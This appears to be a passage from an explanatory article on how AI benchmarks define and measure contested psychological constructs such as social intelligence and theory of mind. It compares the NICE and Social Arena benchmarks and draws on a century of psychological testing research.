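# Contested Psychological Constructs in AI Benchmarks: Why Definitions Matter

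## From a psychological term to a benchmark score

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with one another and sometimes with people. Some benchmarks test a narrow skill, such as writing a correct database query. Others are named after a psychological attribute, such as social intelligence, emotional intelligence or theory of mind (broadly, attributing mental states such as beliefs and desires). Psychologists have never agreed on definitions of these attributes, so whoever builds the benchmark has to choose one. That choice affects which tasks go into the test, which answers count as right and what a high score means.

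Two benchmarks from 2026 define social intelligence differently, although both cite the same 1920 essay by the psychologist Edward Thorndike. In May, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) presented *NICE* as, to their knowledge, the first systematic and comprehensive diagnostic benchmark for artificial social intelligence. In October, *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which does not cite *NICE*, claimed the first systematic and comprehensive definition and evaluation of social intelligence in language models. *NICE* defines social intelligence as the capacity to understand, integrate into and adapt to social environments, with 11 dimensions that include moral judgement and learning from feedback. *Social Arena* defines it as the ability to infer mental states and to behave suitably in context while keeping to a role. A model that improved only at learning from people's reactions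 would therefore gain social intelligence under the definition in *NICE* but not under the one in *Social Arena*.

Neither team has made a mistake here. Each needed a definition, and psychology had no agreed one to offer.

### Constructs and operational definitions

Social intelligence is a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from behaviour. Cheerfulness is also a construct, but height is not, because people can observe it directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". To say that someone has the attribute is to predict, with some probability, how that person will act in certain situations.

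Testing for a construct requires first deciding which behaviour will count. An operational definition does this by specifying the procedure, tasks and scoring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) gives the example of Edward Tolman, a psychologist who studied problem-solving in rats and defined hunger as the time since the last feeding. Any laboratory that records feeding times can apply that definition. But Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that a theorist who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food will not accept it, because it ignores factors such as how much energy the animal has spent since it ate.

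### From phenomenon to claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and looked at four parts of each. The phenomenon is what the benchmark's creators want to measure, the task is what the model has to do, the metric turns the model's answers into a number, and the claim is what the creators then conclude about the phenomenon. The paper illustrates these parts with GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. The table shows GSM8K alongside the two benchmarks of social intelligence.

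| | GSM8K | NICE | Social Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Multi-step mathematical reasoning | Social intelligence, in 11 dimensions | Social intelligence, in three parts |
| Task | Give a short answer to a word problem | Rank three responses to a social situation from best to worst | Write a character's thoughts and next move in a scene |
| Metric | Exact match with the correct answer | Exact match with a ranking that experts set | Human votes between pairs of models, converted to Elo ratings (a system from chess) |
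| Claim | The score says something about informal reasoning ability | Models outscore people on average but are weak in communication | Models understand social situations better than they act in them |

The early links are easy to justify for GSM8K, because its multi-step word problems plainly require multi-step reasoning and anyone can check the answers by redoing the arithmetic. The benchmark still has weaknesses, according to Bean and colleagues. Its problems test reading comprehension as well as logic, arithmetic slips can lower a score meant to reflect reasoning, and models do markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They are more cautious about treating the score as evidence of "logical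 reasoning", so the last link, from score to claim, needs checking even in this easy case.

The difficulty in measuring social intelligence starts with defining the term and affects every later step, including the score. Correct answers can't be verified by calculation, so they depend on human judgment. In NICE, researchers with a background in psychology set the correct ranking, and a panel of trained evaluators checked it. In Social Arena, the better answer is the one most of the annotators preferred. If annotators replaced the experts, or if NICE used Brazilian settings instead of Chinese ones, some of the right answers may well change even though the models stayed the same.

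Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the same passage from word to number with a scheme that they adapt from political science. It has four levels:

1. The background concept is everything that people mean by a term.
2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which spells out what observable things the concept causes or consists in.
3. The measurement instrument is the working apparatus, such as annotation guidelines, scoring rules and ways of adding up.
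4. The measurements are the numbers that come out.

The paper's running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every idea of what counts as demeaning. To systematise it, a team might pick particular groups and list linguistic patterns to count, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The instrument would be a set of trained annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up the counts. The next step, called interrogation, is to ask whether the definition and the instrument are any good. When the researchers did this in their own industry work, they found that they had missed the pattern of calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

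The two schemes map onto each other fairly easily. Bean and colleagues' phenomenon splits into a background concept and a systematised one. The task and metric together make up the instrument, and the scores are the measurements. Wallach and colleagues' scheme has no separate level for the claim, which is one reason to keep using Bean and colleagues' chain as well.

This distinction matters for social intelligence because NICE and Social Arena share a background concept but systematise it differently. It also separates two kinds of objection. Someone who thinks that morality is not part of social intelligence is objecting to the definition behind NICE, and better-written items will not resolve that disagreement. If the complaint is that an item is ambiguous, the objection is to the instrument, and rewriting the item may be enough. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers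 often go directly from the background concept to the instrument. The definition is then left implicit in guidelines and scoring code, where users, policymakers and psychologists will struggle to find it, let alone challenge it.

### Undefined, vague and contested constructs

A definition can be missing in more than one way. A construct is undefined when a paper only names it, as in a little over a fifth of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed.

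A definition is vague when it leaves important cases open. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two stereotyping benchmarks that define a stereotype only in general terms. Both relied on crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), who had to decide for themselves whether, say, a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. They may have reached contradictory answers.

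A contested construct is one for which competent researchers hold several incompatible definitions, each of which may be clear. Cronbach and Meehl imagined two psychologists who both study aggressiveness. One defines it as open assault on other people, while the other also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not, and collecting more of the same evidence cannot resolve their disagreement.

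The remedies differ accordingly. Authors can cure vagueness by writing a more exact definition. Doing so for a contested construct only makes it plainer what the disagreement is about. (The two are easy to run together: Bean and colleagues count a definition as contested if the phenomenon has many possible definitions or if it has no clear one.)

By this standard, GSM8K is an easy case only by comparison. Wallach and colleagues note that mathematical reasoning has several contested meanings in education research, and benchmarks have started from different ones. The MATH paper discusses problem-solving abilities, while the FrontierMath paper considers what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Purposes also differ. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) observes that a software engineer may want to know whether a model will be accurate in a particular product, while a cognitive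 scientist wants to compare it with human thinking, and both will speak of mathematical ability. GSM8K remains manageable because all these people would mark the same answers correct. People who disagree about social intelligence may not agree even on which answers are correct.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a score is when someone repeats the measurement, regardless of what the score measures. Construct validity is how well the score supports claims about the construct. A test can be very reliable and still have little construct validity.

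One item in NICE shows the gap. It describes a first meeting, and one of the possible responses is to bow at 180 degrees. About 71% of the human participants ranked that response worst. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 put it second in each of three runs, so the result is reliable. Whether it reveals a social failing is harder to say. Asked to explain, a human participant called the bow implausible, while GPT-5.5 took it as a sign of politeness. The model may have misjudged a social boundary, or it may have failed to picture what a bow of 180 degrees would look like. (Qi and colleagues also use the word "reliability" for expert ratings of how clear and stable an item and its answer key are. That is a different matter from getting the same score twice.)

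If a test defines the construct it measures, the question of validity disappears, and this idea once appealed strongly to psychologists. In 1923 Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test". He offered this as a narrow starting point, to serve until further observation allowed a wider definition, and he regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word, since the ordinary meaning of intelligence is much broader. When Army testers reported that the average "mental age" of American adults was about fourteen, the public had confused the two meanings and concluded that the country was a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring replied that the figure held only for intelligence as the tests tested it, and that skill and knowledge presumably keep growing throughout adult life.

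Four years later the physicist Percy Bridgman gave the idea its general form. He had produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to devise new ways of measuring them. In 1927 he wrote that by a concept we mean "nothing more than a set of operations". He accepted the odd consequence that length measured by ruler and length measured by light signal are strictly two concepts and should have two names. By the same reasoning, NICE and Social Arena measure two different things, and at least one of those things needs a new name. Psychologists took up the doctrine more eagerly than anyone else, calling it operationism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, strict operationism has the awkward result that every test is automatically valid, because the measuring procedure is the whole meaning of the concept.

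Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test authors should investigate before publishing a test. For many tests, it could find nothing definite to check the scores against. To address this problem, a subcommittee of Meehl and R. C. Challman first formulated the idea of construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper developed it for attributes that no single procedure or criterion adequately defines.

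In their invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But once somebody says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the investigator has to consider rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The investigator then finds that the test correlates at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, at 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition now looks like a poor explanation and anxiety a fairly good one. No single figure proves this, and their paper warns against concluding that a test simply "is valid" instead of saying how far it is valid.

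Later writers sort such evidence into kinds, four of which matter most for benchmarks.

Content evidence concerns only whether the items cover the whole construct as the benchmark defines it. Social Arena has a gap here because role-playing is one of the three parts of its definition, but annotators do not rate it separately. Their nine ratings cover mental states, the character's thinking as a whole, and behaviour.

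Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same construct. If NICE and Social Arena measure the same construct, they should rank models in roughly the same order.

Discriminant evidence shows that tests of different constructs agree less than tests of the same construct. As an example of a failure, Wallach and colleagues cite some mathematics tests on which a model's scores correlate with how often particular numbers occur in its training data, although that frequency should have nothing to do with reasoning.

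Predictive evidence shows that a score forecasts something outside the test. An employer does not care whether an applicant can manipulate blocks, as Cronbach and Meehl put it, but may care a great deal about something the block test predicts. Similarly, a social intelligence benchmark would have predictive evidence if its scores predicted which customer-service model people complain about least.

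Convergent evidence is the hardest of these to interpret when the construct is contested. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that when two tests that should agree do not, there is no way to know whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the formulation of the construct. If the tests share a definition, any mismatch must come from the tests themselves, but without a shared definition it may also come from the definitions.

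Psychologists have names for two mistakes people make when they judge tests by their labels instead of the evidence. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name. A reader would commit it by averaging a model's results on NICE and Social Arena into one "social intelligence" score without evidence that the two agree. The jangle fallacy is the opposite mistake of assuming that tests with different names measure different things. Some questionnaires sold as tests of emotional intelligence, for example, mostly measure personality or IQ.

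Both mistakes are easy to make with AI benchmarks, because even specialists label them inconsistently. EmoBench has emotional intelligence in its title, and Qi and colleagues list it under that heading, but Wang and colleagues list it under theory of mind. They list EQ-Bench 3 under social intelligence, although its author also calls it an emotional intelligence benchmark. The labels alone don't show whether these three terms refer to one, two or three constructs.

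## How psychologists have defined and tested social intelligence

Psychologists have been defining social intelligence for about a century, so AI researchers have many definitions to choose from. Some psychologists define it as understanding other people, some as getting along with them, and some as knowing how social life works. Test results have conflicted too, partly because psychologists measured social intelligence in such different ways. The results could have narrowed the choice if, for example, tests based on one definition had agreed with each other and predicted how people behave.

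### Definitions from 1920 to 2006

The usual starting point is Thorndike's (1920) *Intelligence and Its Uses*, an article in *Harper's Monthly Magazine*. Thorndike wrote that people have varying amounts of different intelligences, and that testing three was enough for ordinary purposes. Mechanical intelligence is for handling things such as guns, boats and mowing machines, and abstract intelligence is for words, numbers and scientific laws. Social intelligence is the ability "to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls", or "to act wisely in human relations".

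He expected people to be fairly consistent within each kind of intelligence, so that a successful politician would usually have made a good salesman, hotel clerk or confidence man. He expected large differences between kinds, so that the best mechanic in a factory might fail as a foreman. He gave examples of both patterns but no figures. If he was right, scores on tests of social intelligence should correlate with one another (convergent evidence) and correlate less with scores on tests of abstract intelligence (discriminant evidence).

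Thorndike was not very hopeful about testing social intelligence. The magazine printed photographs of faces with his article, and he suggested asking a child which lady was worried, or which one the child would ask for help. But he doubted that pictures could stand in for real people. He wrote that social intelligence "eludes the formal standardized conditions of the testing laboratory" because it needs people to respond to, time to adapt, and the use of face, voice and gesture.

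Later psychologists kept some parts of his definition and dropped others. The table shows seven definitions, most of them collected in *Social Intelligence*, a review of the field by Weis and Süß (2005).

| Year | Psychologists | Social intelligence is | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Thorndike | Understanding and managing people, and acting wisely with them | Understanding and acting |
| 1927 | Moss and Hunt | Getting along with others | Acting |
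| 1933 | Vernon | Knowledge of social matters, insight into strangers' moods and traits, and ease in society | Understanding and acting |
| 1947 | Wedeck | Judging people's feelings, moods and motives correctly | Understanding |
| 1967 | Guilford | Thirty separate abilities for dealing with information about behaviour | Mainly understanding |
| 1987 | Cantor and Kihlstrom | A person's fund of knowledge about the social world | Knowledge |
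| 2006 | Goleman | Social awareness, and the facility to behave effectively with people | Understanding and acting |

The main split is between understanding and acting. Take someone who judges other people's motives shrewdly but is so blunt that colleagues avoid him. By Wedeck's definition he is socially intelligent, and by Moss and Hunt's he isn't. Thorndike's definition asks for both abilities and leaves open how to rate a person who has only one. Apart from his, Weis and Süß found only one definition that covered both, which was Vernon's. (Daniel Goleman, a psychologist and journalist known for his bestsellers on emotional intelligence, published his a year after their review.)

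J. P. Guilford's scheme was the most elaborate. He classified every intellectual ability by three things: the mental operation it needs, the kind of content it works on, and the form of the result. Five operations, four kinds of content and six forms of result give 120 abilities. One of the four kinds of content is behaviour, so 5 × 6 = 30 of the abilities are social. One of these is the ability to see which behaviours belong together. To test it, Guilford's group showed people three facial expressions and asked which of four others fitted with them.

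In 1987, Nancy Cantor and John Kihlstrom defined social intelligence as a body of information rather than an ability. Their later chapter, *Social Intelligence* (Kihlstrom and Cantor, 2000), points out that the word "intelligence" can mean a body of information, as in "Central Intelligence Agency", or the capacity to learn and reason, as in "intelligence test". The 1987 definition also affects test design, because they argued that open-ended questions come closer to real social problems than questions with one correct answer. In 2002, a team led by Lee followed that advice by asking people to describe well-known figures such as Oprah Winfrey, and gave higher scores for mentioning more distinct characteristics. The score did not measure accuracy, which Wedeck would presumably have wanted to test.

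Other psychologists drew up longer lists of components. Kang, Day and Meara (2005), in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*, cite a 1989 list that includes moral judgement, a 1986 list that includes social anxiety, and a 1993 list that includes being warm and caring. Nobody derived these lists from an explicit theory, and Kang and colleagues think the lack of one probably helped the components and their tests to multiply. An AI researcher can therefore find a precedent for almost any choice of components. NICE and Social Arena treated moral judgement differently, and each could have cited psychologists in support.

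### The George Washington test

Moss, Hunt and their colleagues turned their definition into one of the first broad tests of the construct, the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. A revised edition from 1955 has five parts:

- Judgment in Social Situations asks for the solution to a social problem.
- Memory for Names and Faces asks people to pick out photographs that they studied earlier.
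- Observation of Human Behavior consists of true-or-false questions about how people function.
- Recognition of the Mental States Behind Words asks which of four mental states or emotions a statement reflects.
- Sense of Humor asks for the best ending to a joke.

Moss and Hunt had defined social intelligence as getting along with others, but this test involves no interaction with others and mostly requires reading, remembering and choosing. This mismatch would matter less if high scorers also did well on other social measures, but Weis and Süß report no evidence that they did. Scores did correlate with verbal intelligence, and the correlation reached .70 in some studies.

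By the late 1930s, several teams had found that paper-and-pencil tests of social intelligence correlated highly with academic tests but not with one another. Kang and colleagues cite a 1937 paper by R. L. Thorndike (Edward's son) and Stein as one of these studies. Edward Thorndike had expected the opposite result. Anyone who relied on the tests' names would have committed both the jingle fallacy, by assuming that the social tests all measured the same thing, and the jangle fallacy, by assuming that they measured something different from a vocabulary test.

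The George Washington test remained in use for decades despite all this. Frank Landy, in *History, Her Story*, dates it to 1926 and notes that psychologists were still giving it in the early 1960s, although most leading specialists in testing had dismissed it by 1960. He describes much of the research in between as a "largely mindless empirical search" for anything that correlated with the scores.

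Guilford's group tried again in the 1960s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. Maureen O'Sullivan and Richard de Mille built 23 new tests from photographs, sounds, cartoons and drawings, using few words. In one published test, people choose the cartoon that best completes a series. In another, the only verbal test in the published set, they read a remark made between two people and decide for which other pair it would mean something different. The tests fell into the groups that the researchers had predicted, and scores were only weakly related to general intelligence. Lee Cronbach, who had been one of the field's leading critics, accepted in 1970 that at least one of the abilities was clearly distinct.

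The work then almost stopped. When Landy asked O'Sullivan about this at a conference in 2005, she said she had had "a life to get on with". She also recalled computer programs that could handle only 30 variables, expensive and clumsy video equipment, and colleagues who cared more about visible behaviour than hidden attributes. The group had concentrated on two of Guilford's five operations, which cover 12 of his 30 social abilities. They also acknowledged that their published tests measured understanding, not behaviour, so even complete success would have left half of Thorndike's definition untested.

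### Four studies that disagree

Between 1978 and 1991 several teams asked whether social intelligence is separate from academic intelligence. Their answers differ, and so do their measurements.

Keating (1978) used three written tests of social intelligence, including one that asks for the most logical solution to a social problem, and three academic tests. The social tests correlated no better with one another than with the academic tests, and they were no better at predicting how well people functioned socially. Keating concluded that social intelligence "lacks empirical coherency". In their reviews, Weis and Süß say that the measure of social functioning came from peers, while Kang and colleagues identify it as an index of social maturity from a personality inventory.

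Ford and Tisak (1983) had judges observe participants in an interview and rate whether they spoke effectively, responded appropriately to questions and used suitable gestures and expressions. The researchers also collected ratings of social skill from the participants and from other people. This time the social measures did agree more with one another than with the academic tests. They also predicted the interview ratings slightly better, explaining 18% of the differences compared with 13% for the academic tests.

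Stricker and Rock (1990) tested both understanding and acting with the same videos, which showed a subordinate talking to a superior. In one part, participants replied aloud in the superior's place, and judges rated how effective and original the replies were. In the other, participants wrote down what was going on, and the researchers scored the descriptions for accuracy. Correlations among the study's social measures ranged from −.08 to .37, with no coherent pattern, while scores on the written descriptions correlated at .30 with verbal intelligence.

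Riggio and colleagues (1991) gave participants a social intelligence test developed by Guilford's group, a standard vocabulary test, and a questionnaire on which they rated their own social skills. Scores on the social intelligence test correlated with vocabulary scores but hardly at all with the self-ratings. Guilford's group had found the test largely independent of general intelligence, but these results suggested that it measured academic ability.

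### How much of the disagreement comes from method

Weis and Süß think much of this disagreement is a method effect. Social intelligence tended to look like academic intelligence when psychologists measured it with written problems, and separate when they used observed behaviour or self-ratings. Both results could appear whether or not the two are separate. Written social problems need the same reading and reasoning as an academic test, so the scores will correlate. Self-ratings have little in common with an academic test, so a low correlation between them is weak evidence of a separate intelligence. Kang and colleagues make the same criticism of Ford and Tisak.

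In a 1990 study, Brown and Anthony collected ratings of people's social behaviour and personality, from the people themselves and from their peers, and added a test of general intelligence. A statistical analysis sorted the scores into three groups: the intelligence test, all the peer ratings, and all the self-ratings. The ratings clustered according to who gave them, and social behaviour did not form a group of its own.

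The usual remedy is a multitrait-multimethod design, in which researchers measure every construct in several ways. Suppose they measure social insight and academic ability, each with one written test and one picture test. If scores on the two written tests correlate closely even though the tests cover different abilities, the format is driving the scores. If scores on the two social insight tests correlate despite their different formats, that supports social insight as a construct. With enough tests, researchers can estimate how much the format and the construct each contribute to the scores.

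In 1995, Wong and colleagues measured academic intelligence, social perception (reading other people) and behaviour in a filmed first meeting between a man and a woman. After controlling for measurement method, they found that social perception correlated at .54 with behaviour in the meeting and at .67 with academic intelligence. People's skill at reading others was more closely related to their academic ability than to how they handled a stranger. If that holds generally, even a well-designed test of social understanding can't replace a test of social behaviour.

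From this and three similar studies, Kang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence has several components and is distinct from academic intelligence. The two were not always clearly separate, however, as correlations between social and academic measures ranged from .13 to .79, compared with .30 to .63 between social components. By a common standard, any form of intelligence should also correlate at least modestly with other forms. In one of the studies, Lee and colleagues (2000) estimated the correlation between social and academic intelligence at .37, but a model that fixed it at zero fitted their data no worse. A social intelligence test can therefore fail by correlating too strongly or too weakly with academic tests, and psychologists have not agreed on how strong the correlation should be.

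Even better-designed studies have used names inconsistently. Wong and colleagues used the test of matching facial expressions from Guilford's group to measure social perception, but two years later Jones and Day used it to measure social knowledge. Wong and colleagues had measured social knowledge differently, partly by asking people to spot breaches of etiquette in drawings. They could distinguish social knowledge from academic ability, but Jones and Day could not. The two teams had measured different things, so this was not a failed replication.

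The method explanation has limits. Riggio and colleagues used a mostly pictorial test and still found an overlap with vocabulary. Stricker and Rock's participants watched videos and answered aloud, but their scores did not cohere. Weis and Süß concede that nonverbal tests do not always separate social from academic intelligence, and they present their explanation as plausible but in need of better studies.

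In their preliminary study, Weis and Süß used written, pictorial and video tasks, and allowed separately for the effect of words. Social understanding, social memory and social knowledge emerged as three related abilities, with correlations between .42 and .50. None of the three matched people's ratings of their own social skills, which mostly reflected personality. Before they began, Weis and Süß had chosen to define social intelligence as a set of mental abilities. They treated social behaviour as something those abilities help to produce, along with mood, aims, personality and the demands of the situation. This is reasonable, since we wouldn't call a person less intelligent for being in a bad mood. But a psychologist who thinks that acting wisely is part of social intelligence would say that they measured only some of it.

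Eight years later, *New Findings About Social Intelligence* (2013), which introduced a multimedia test, reported that tests of social intelligence still agreed poorly with one another and were still hard to distinguish from academic tests. The paper names conceptual ambiguity and a shortage of good nonverbal tests as possible causes. But using pictures and videos does not determine which answer is correct. In *Social Understanding*, researchers at the University of Wuppertal call finding and justifying the correct answer one of the major challenges in testing people in social contexts.

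### The same trouble with theory of mind

Theory of mind looks like a better prospect, because it seems much narrower and psychologists have a set of well-known tasks for it. Two of the most popular are Strange Stories and Reading the Mind in the Eyes. In Strange Stories, people read about someone who says something that isn't literally true, such as a white lie or an ironic remark, and explain why the character said it. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, people look at photographs of the area around the eyes and choose which of four words describes what the person in each photograph is thinking or feeling.

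If both tasks measure one ability, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, report an average correlation of .089 across 27 samples. Even the top of their uncertainty range, which runs from just below zero to .178, is low. They also list studies in which each of these tasks failed to correlate with others, and some in which tests of false belief (whether someone can tell that another person is mistaken) failed to correlate with each other. That list may be selective, because they were arguing against a view they consider harmful to autistic people. The average correlation is less open to this concern because it comes from a systematic review.

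Language skills can't usually influence both the Strange Stories and the eyes task as strongly as some research suggests. According to Gernsbacher and Yergeau, vocabulary has accounted for more than three quarters of the differences in Strange Stories scores in some research, and vocabulary and grammar for nearly half of those in the eyes task. If one set of language skills had that much influence on both tasks in the same people, the two tasks would correlate well above .089.

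More recent work on adults has found a little more order. Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, gave five measures to 207 American students:

- Strange Stories;
- a short version of the eyes task;
- a test of false beliefs about other people's beliefs;
- a task in which people describe what two animated triangles are doing;
- a questionnaire about how well they understand other people's points of view.

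The ten correlations between these measures ranged from −.03 to .27. Strange Stories and the eyes task correlated at .08, almost the same as the earlier average. Vocabulary was not a strong influence here, and its correlations with the measures were no higher than .25. Warnell and Redcay had earlier found even less agreement among a different set of adult tasks, with correlations from about −.12 to .13.

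The highest figure, .27, was for Strange Stories and the test of false beliefs, and it barely changed when Montgomery and colleagues allowed for vocabulary, attention, memory and family background. This fits Quesque and Rossetti's argument that both tasks require people to keep track of a point of view different from their own. They thought people could do the eyes and triangle tasks merely by recognising what they see. As they predicted, the eyes task did not group with Strange Stories and false belief, but the triangle task did, which they had not predicted. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that these three tasks all require people to explain characters' actions within a story.

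They conclude that theory of mind is not a single ability, although it may contain a component that several tasks share. This conclusion calls for some caution because several of the tasks were not very internally consistent, which alone tends to lower correlations between tasks. Even so, a researcher using only the eyes task could easily reach different conclusions about someone's theory of mind than one using only Strange Stories.

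### An attempt to agree on terms

François Quesque also helped organise an attempt to clarify the vocabulary. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (Quesque, Apperly and colleagues, 2024), a panel of 45 specialists answered open-ended questions about what the terms in their field mean. The panel included psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers, some of them among the best-known researchers on theory of mind. From the answers, the panel worked out one recommended definition for each term it wanted to keep, and the paper reports how many members agreed with each.

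The clearest result concerned the general ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, intentions and emotions, to oneself and others. The panel recommended calling this "mentalizing", and 90% agreed with the definition. About two thirds of the panel had been using that word as an exact synonym of "theory of mind". To end the duplication, Quesque and colleagues narrowed "theory of mind" to mean using everyday knowledge about minds, such as the fact that different people can have different beliefs, to think about mental states. This makes theory of mind only one way of mentalizing, and 80% of the panel agreed.

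They limited "empathy" to experiencing another person's feelings while keeping them distinct from one's own, with 82.5% agreement. They also recommended dropping several terms, including "mindreading" and "cognitive empathy", which would both become "mentalizing".

Agreed definitions help when a dispute is only about words. Two researchers who realise they are using "mindreading" and "cognitive empathy" for the same ability can now both say "mentalizing" and stop arguing. Quesque and colleagues believe that much of the disagreement in the literature is of this kind and comes from poor communication between fields. The level of agreement across such a mixed panel gives this view some support. But the panel did not agree unanimously on any definition, and Quesque and colleagues caution that co-authors do not necessarily accept all of them. The organisers also chose the panel themselves and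 acknowledge that it may not represent the field.

Habits may also be slow to change. Montgomery and colleagues, whose paper came out about eight months after the lexicon, still use "theory of mind" for the attribution of mental states in general, which the panel wanted to call mentalizing. One paper is weak evidence, especially since they may have written most of it before the lexicon appeared. Quesque and colleagues had expected some resistance because the older usage is so well established.

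The larger gap is that the lexicon defines terms without specifying which tests measure the things they name. Strange Stories and Reading the Mind in the Eyes both require people to attribute mental states, so both still count as tests of mentalizing, but their results agree no better than before. The panel also did not define social intelligence. An AI researcher who adopts the lexicon can write "mentalizing about beliefs" and expect specialists to understand, but still has to decide which tasks to use and which answers to accept as correct.

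## How AI researchers build tests of social intelligence

Like tests of social intelligence, many other AI benchmarks test something that has no agreed definition. Bean and colleagues found a definition of the phenomenon being tested in 78.2% of the benchmark papers they reviewed, and judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. They found evidence of construct validity in only 53.4% of the papers.

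### How far to trust the survey

The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine specialists read those 522, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

The standard for evidence of validity was low. A benchmark's creators only had to suggest that their design captured what users want. Firmer evidence was rarer: 35.2% of the papers compared results with another benchmark that measured something similar, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

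The figures on definitions are rough, and they support only the estimate that about half of the phenomena are contested. Two specialists independently reviewed a sample of 46 papers. They agreed on whether a definition was contested only 48.8% of the time, and on whether there was a definition at all 53.7% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. The appendix lists 225 contested phenomena and 203 with an agreed definition, which would make the contested ones a slight majority.

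In about 96% of cases, the reviewers judged that a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition. A reader who checks only whether the conclusion fits the definition will therefore seldom find a fault, even when other researchers would reject the definition.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It also ends too early to include the four most recent tests of social intelligence discussed below.

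### From quizzes to role-play

Social IQa, which Maarten Sap and colleagues released in 2019, is a multiple-choice test of social common sense. According to Qi and colleagues, crowdworkers wrote the questions, starting from a database called ATOMIC. A question might ask what someone who spills coffee on a stranger will want to do next.

SOTOPIA, which Xuhui Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, uses role-play instead of questions. A model plays a character with a goal and talks to another character over several turns. An LLM judge (a language model that marks other models' answers) then grades the model.

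Most datasets of the time were closer to Social IQa in what they tested. In *Social Intelligence Data Infrastructure*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) sorted 480 datasets published between 2001 and 2023. Of these, 64.2% dealt mainly with understanding people's intentions, beliefs and emotions, 22.7% with social behaviour, and 3.8% with the social setting, such as norms and culture. The rest combined several of these. Li and colleagues complained that AI research still lacked a precise and complete definition of social intelligence, and they offered their three categories as a standard. NICE and Social Arena use other categories and do not cite theirs.

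Two benchmarks from 2025 were designed to test understanding and behaviour together. For one of them, *SOCIALEVAL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hired screenwriters to write 153 branching stories. In one story, a bullied student can turn to a teacher for help, and what he says determines which episode comes next. A typical story has six or seven episodes and about nine possible routes, but only one or two endings in which the main character gets what he wants. A separate set of 2,493 multiple-choice questions tests whether a model can pick the remark that shows a particular ability, such as persuasion.

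*SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) uses 2,221 real conversations from a Chinese social networking app. Each stops just after the other person says something difficult to answer. The model analyses what that person wants and feels, then writes a reply. Human raters marked the answers for 312 conversations.

| Benchmark | Working definition | Task | Scorer | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
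| SocialEval | Behaving wisely with people to achieve social goals | Choose a character's next remark; match remarks to abilities | Endings and answers that the writers fixed | 20 graduate students |
| SI-Bench | Understanding others and acting wisely in human relations | Analyse a real conversation and write the next message | Three graduate students | One graduate student |
| NICE | Understanding, integrating into and adapting to social environments | Rank three responses | Exact match with the experts' ranking | 14 Chinese-speaking adults |
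| Social Arena | Inferring mental states and behaving suitably while keeping to a role | Write a character's thoughts and next move | Votes by trained annotators | None |

### Choosing the abilities

Qi and colleagues asked experts which abilities to include in NICE. The team drew up a first list from eight theories of human social intelligence, recent reviews of AI research and interviews with ten experts. Sixteen experts then rated each part of the list for how necessary, relevant and distinct it was. Five met to settle the remaining disputes by anonymous vote, and nine compared the parts to set each part's weight. Altogether 23 people took part, some at several stages.

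The result has four categories, which cover understanding people, interacting with them, learning from experience and following norms. These divide into 11 dimensions and then into 34 narrower abilities. A few of these abilities would look odd in a test for people. The social responsibility dimension, for example, includes explaining how the model reached its decision and protecting state secrets.

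Wang and colleagues grouped the abilities they found in existing AI benchmarks into three types: role-playing, reasoning about mental states, and choosing suitable behaviour. They included role-playing because language models can drift out of character, while people naturally keep a consistent character. For mental states, they borrowed seven categories from a review of theory of mind tests for young children: emotions, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal communication.

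The panel makes the list behind NICE less dependent on a few people's opinions. But Qi and colleagues chose the experts partly for their experience with AI tools, and the experts rated a list the team had already drafted. Their approval shows that such people find the list acceptable, but not that they would have rejected the three abilities in Social Arena, which nobody asked them to consider.

### Choosing the situations

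No test can include every social situation, so its creators have to take a sample. Wang and colleagues built theirs from a grid with six features:

- whether the scene includes a user whom the model must serve (2 options);
- whether it involves two people or a group (2);
- the kind of relationship, such as family or buyer and seller (5);
- whether one side's gain is the other's loss, both can lose or both can gain (3);
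- the need at stake, such as safety or belonging (5);
- whether the setting is formal (2).

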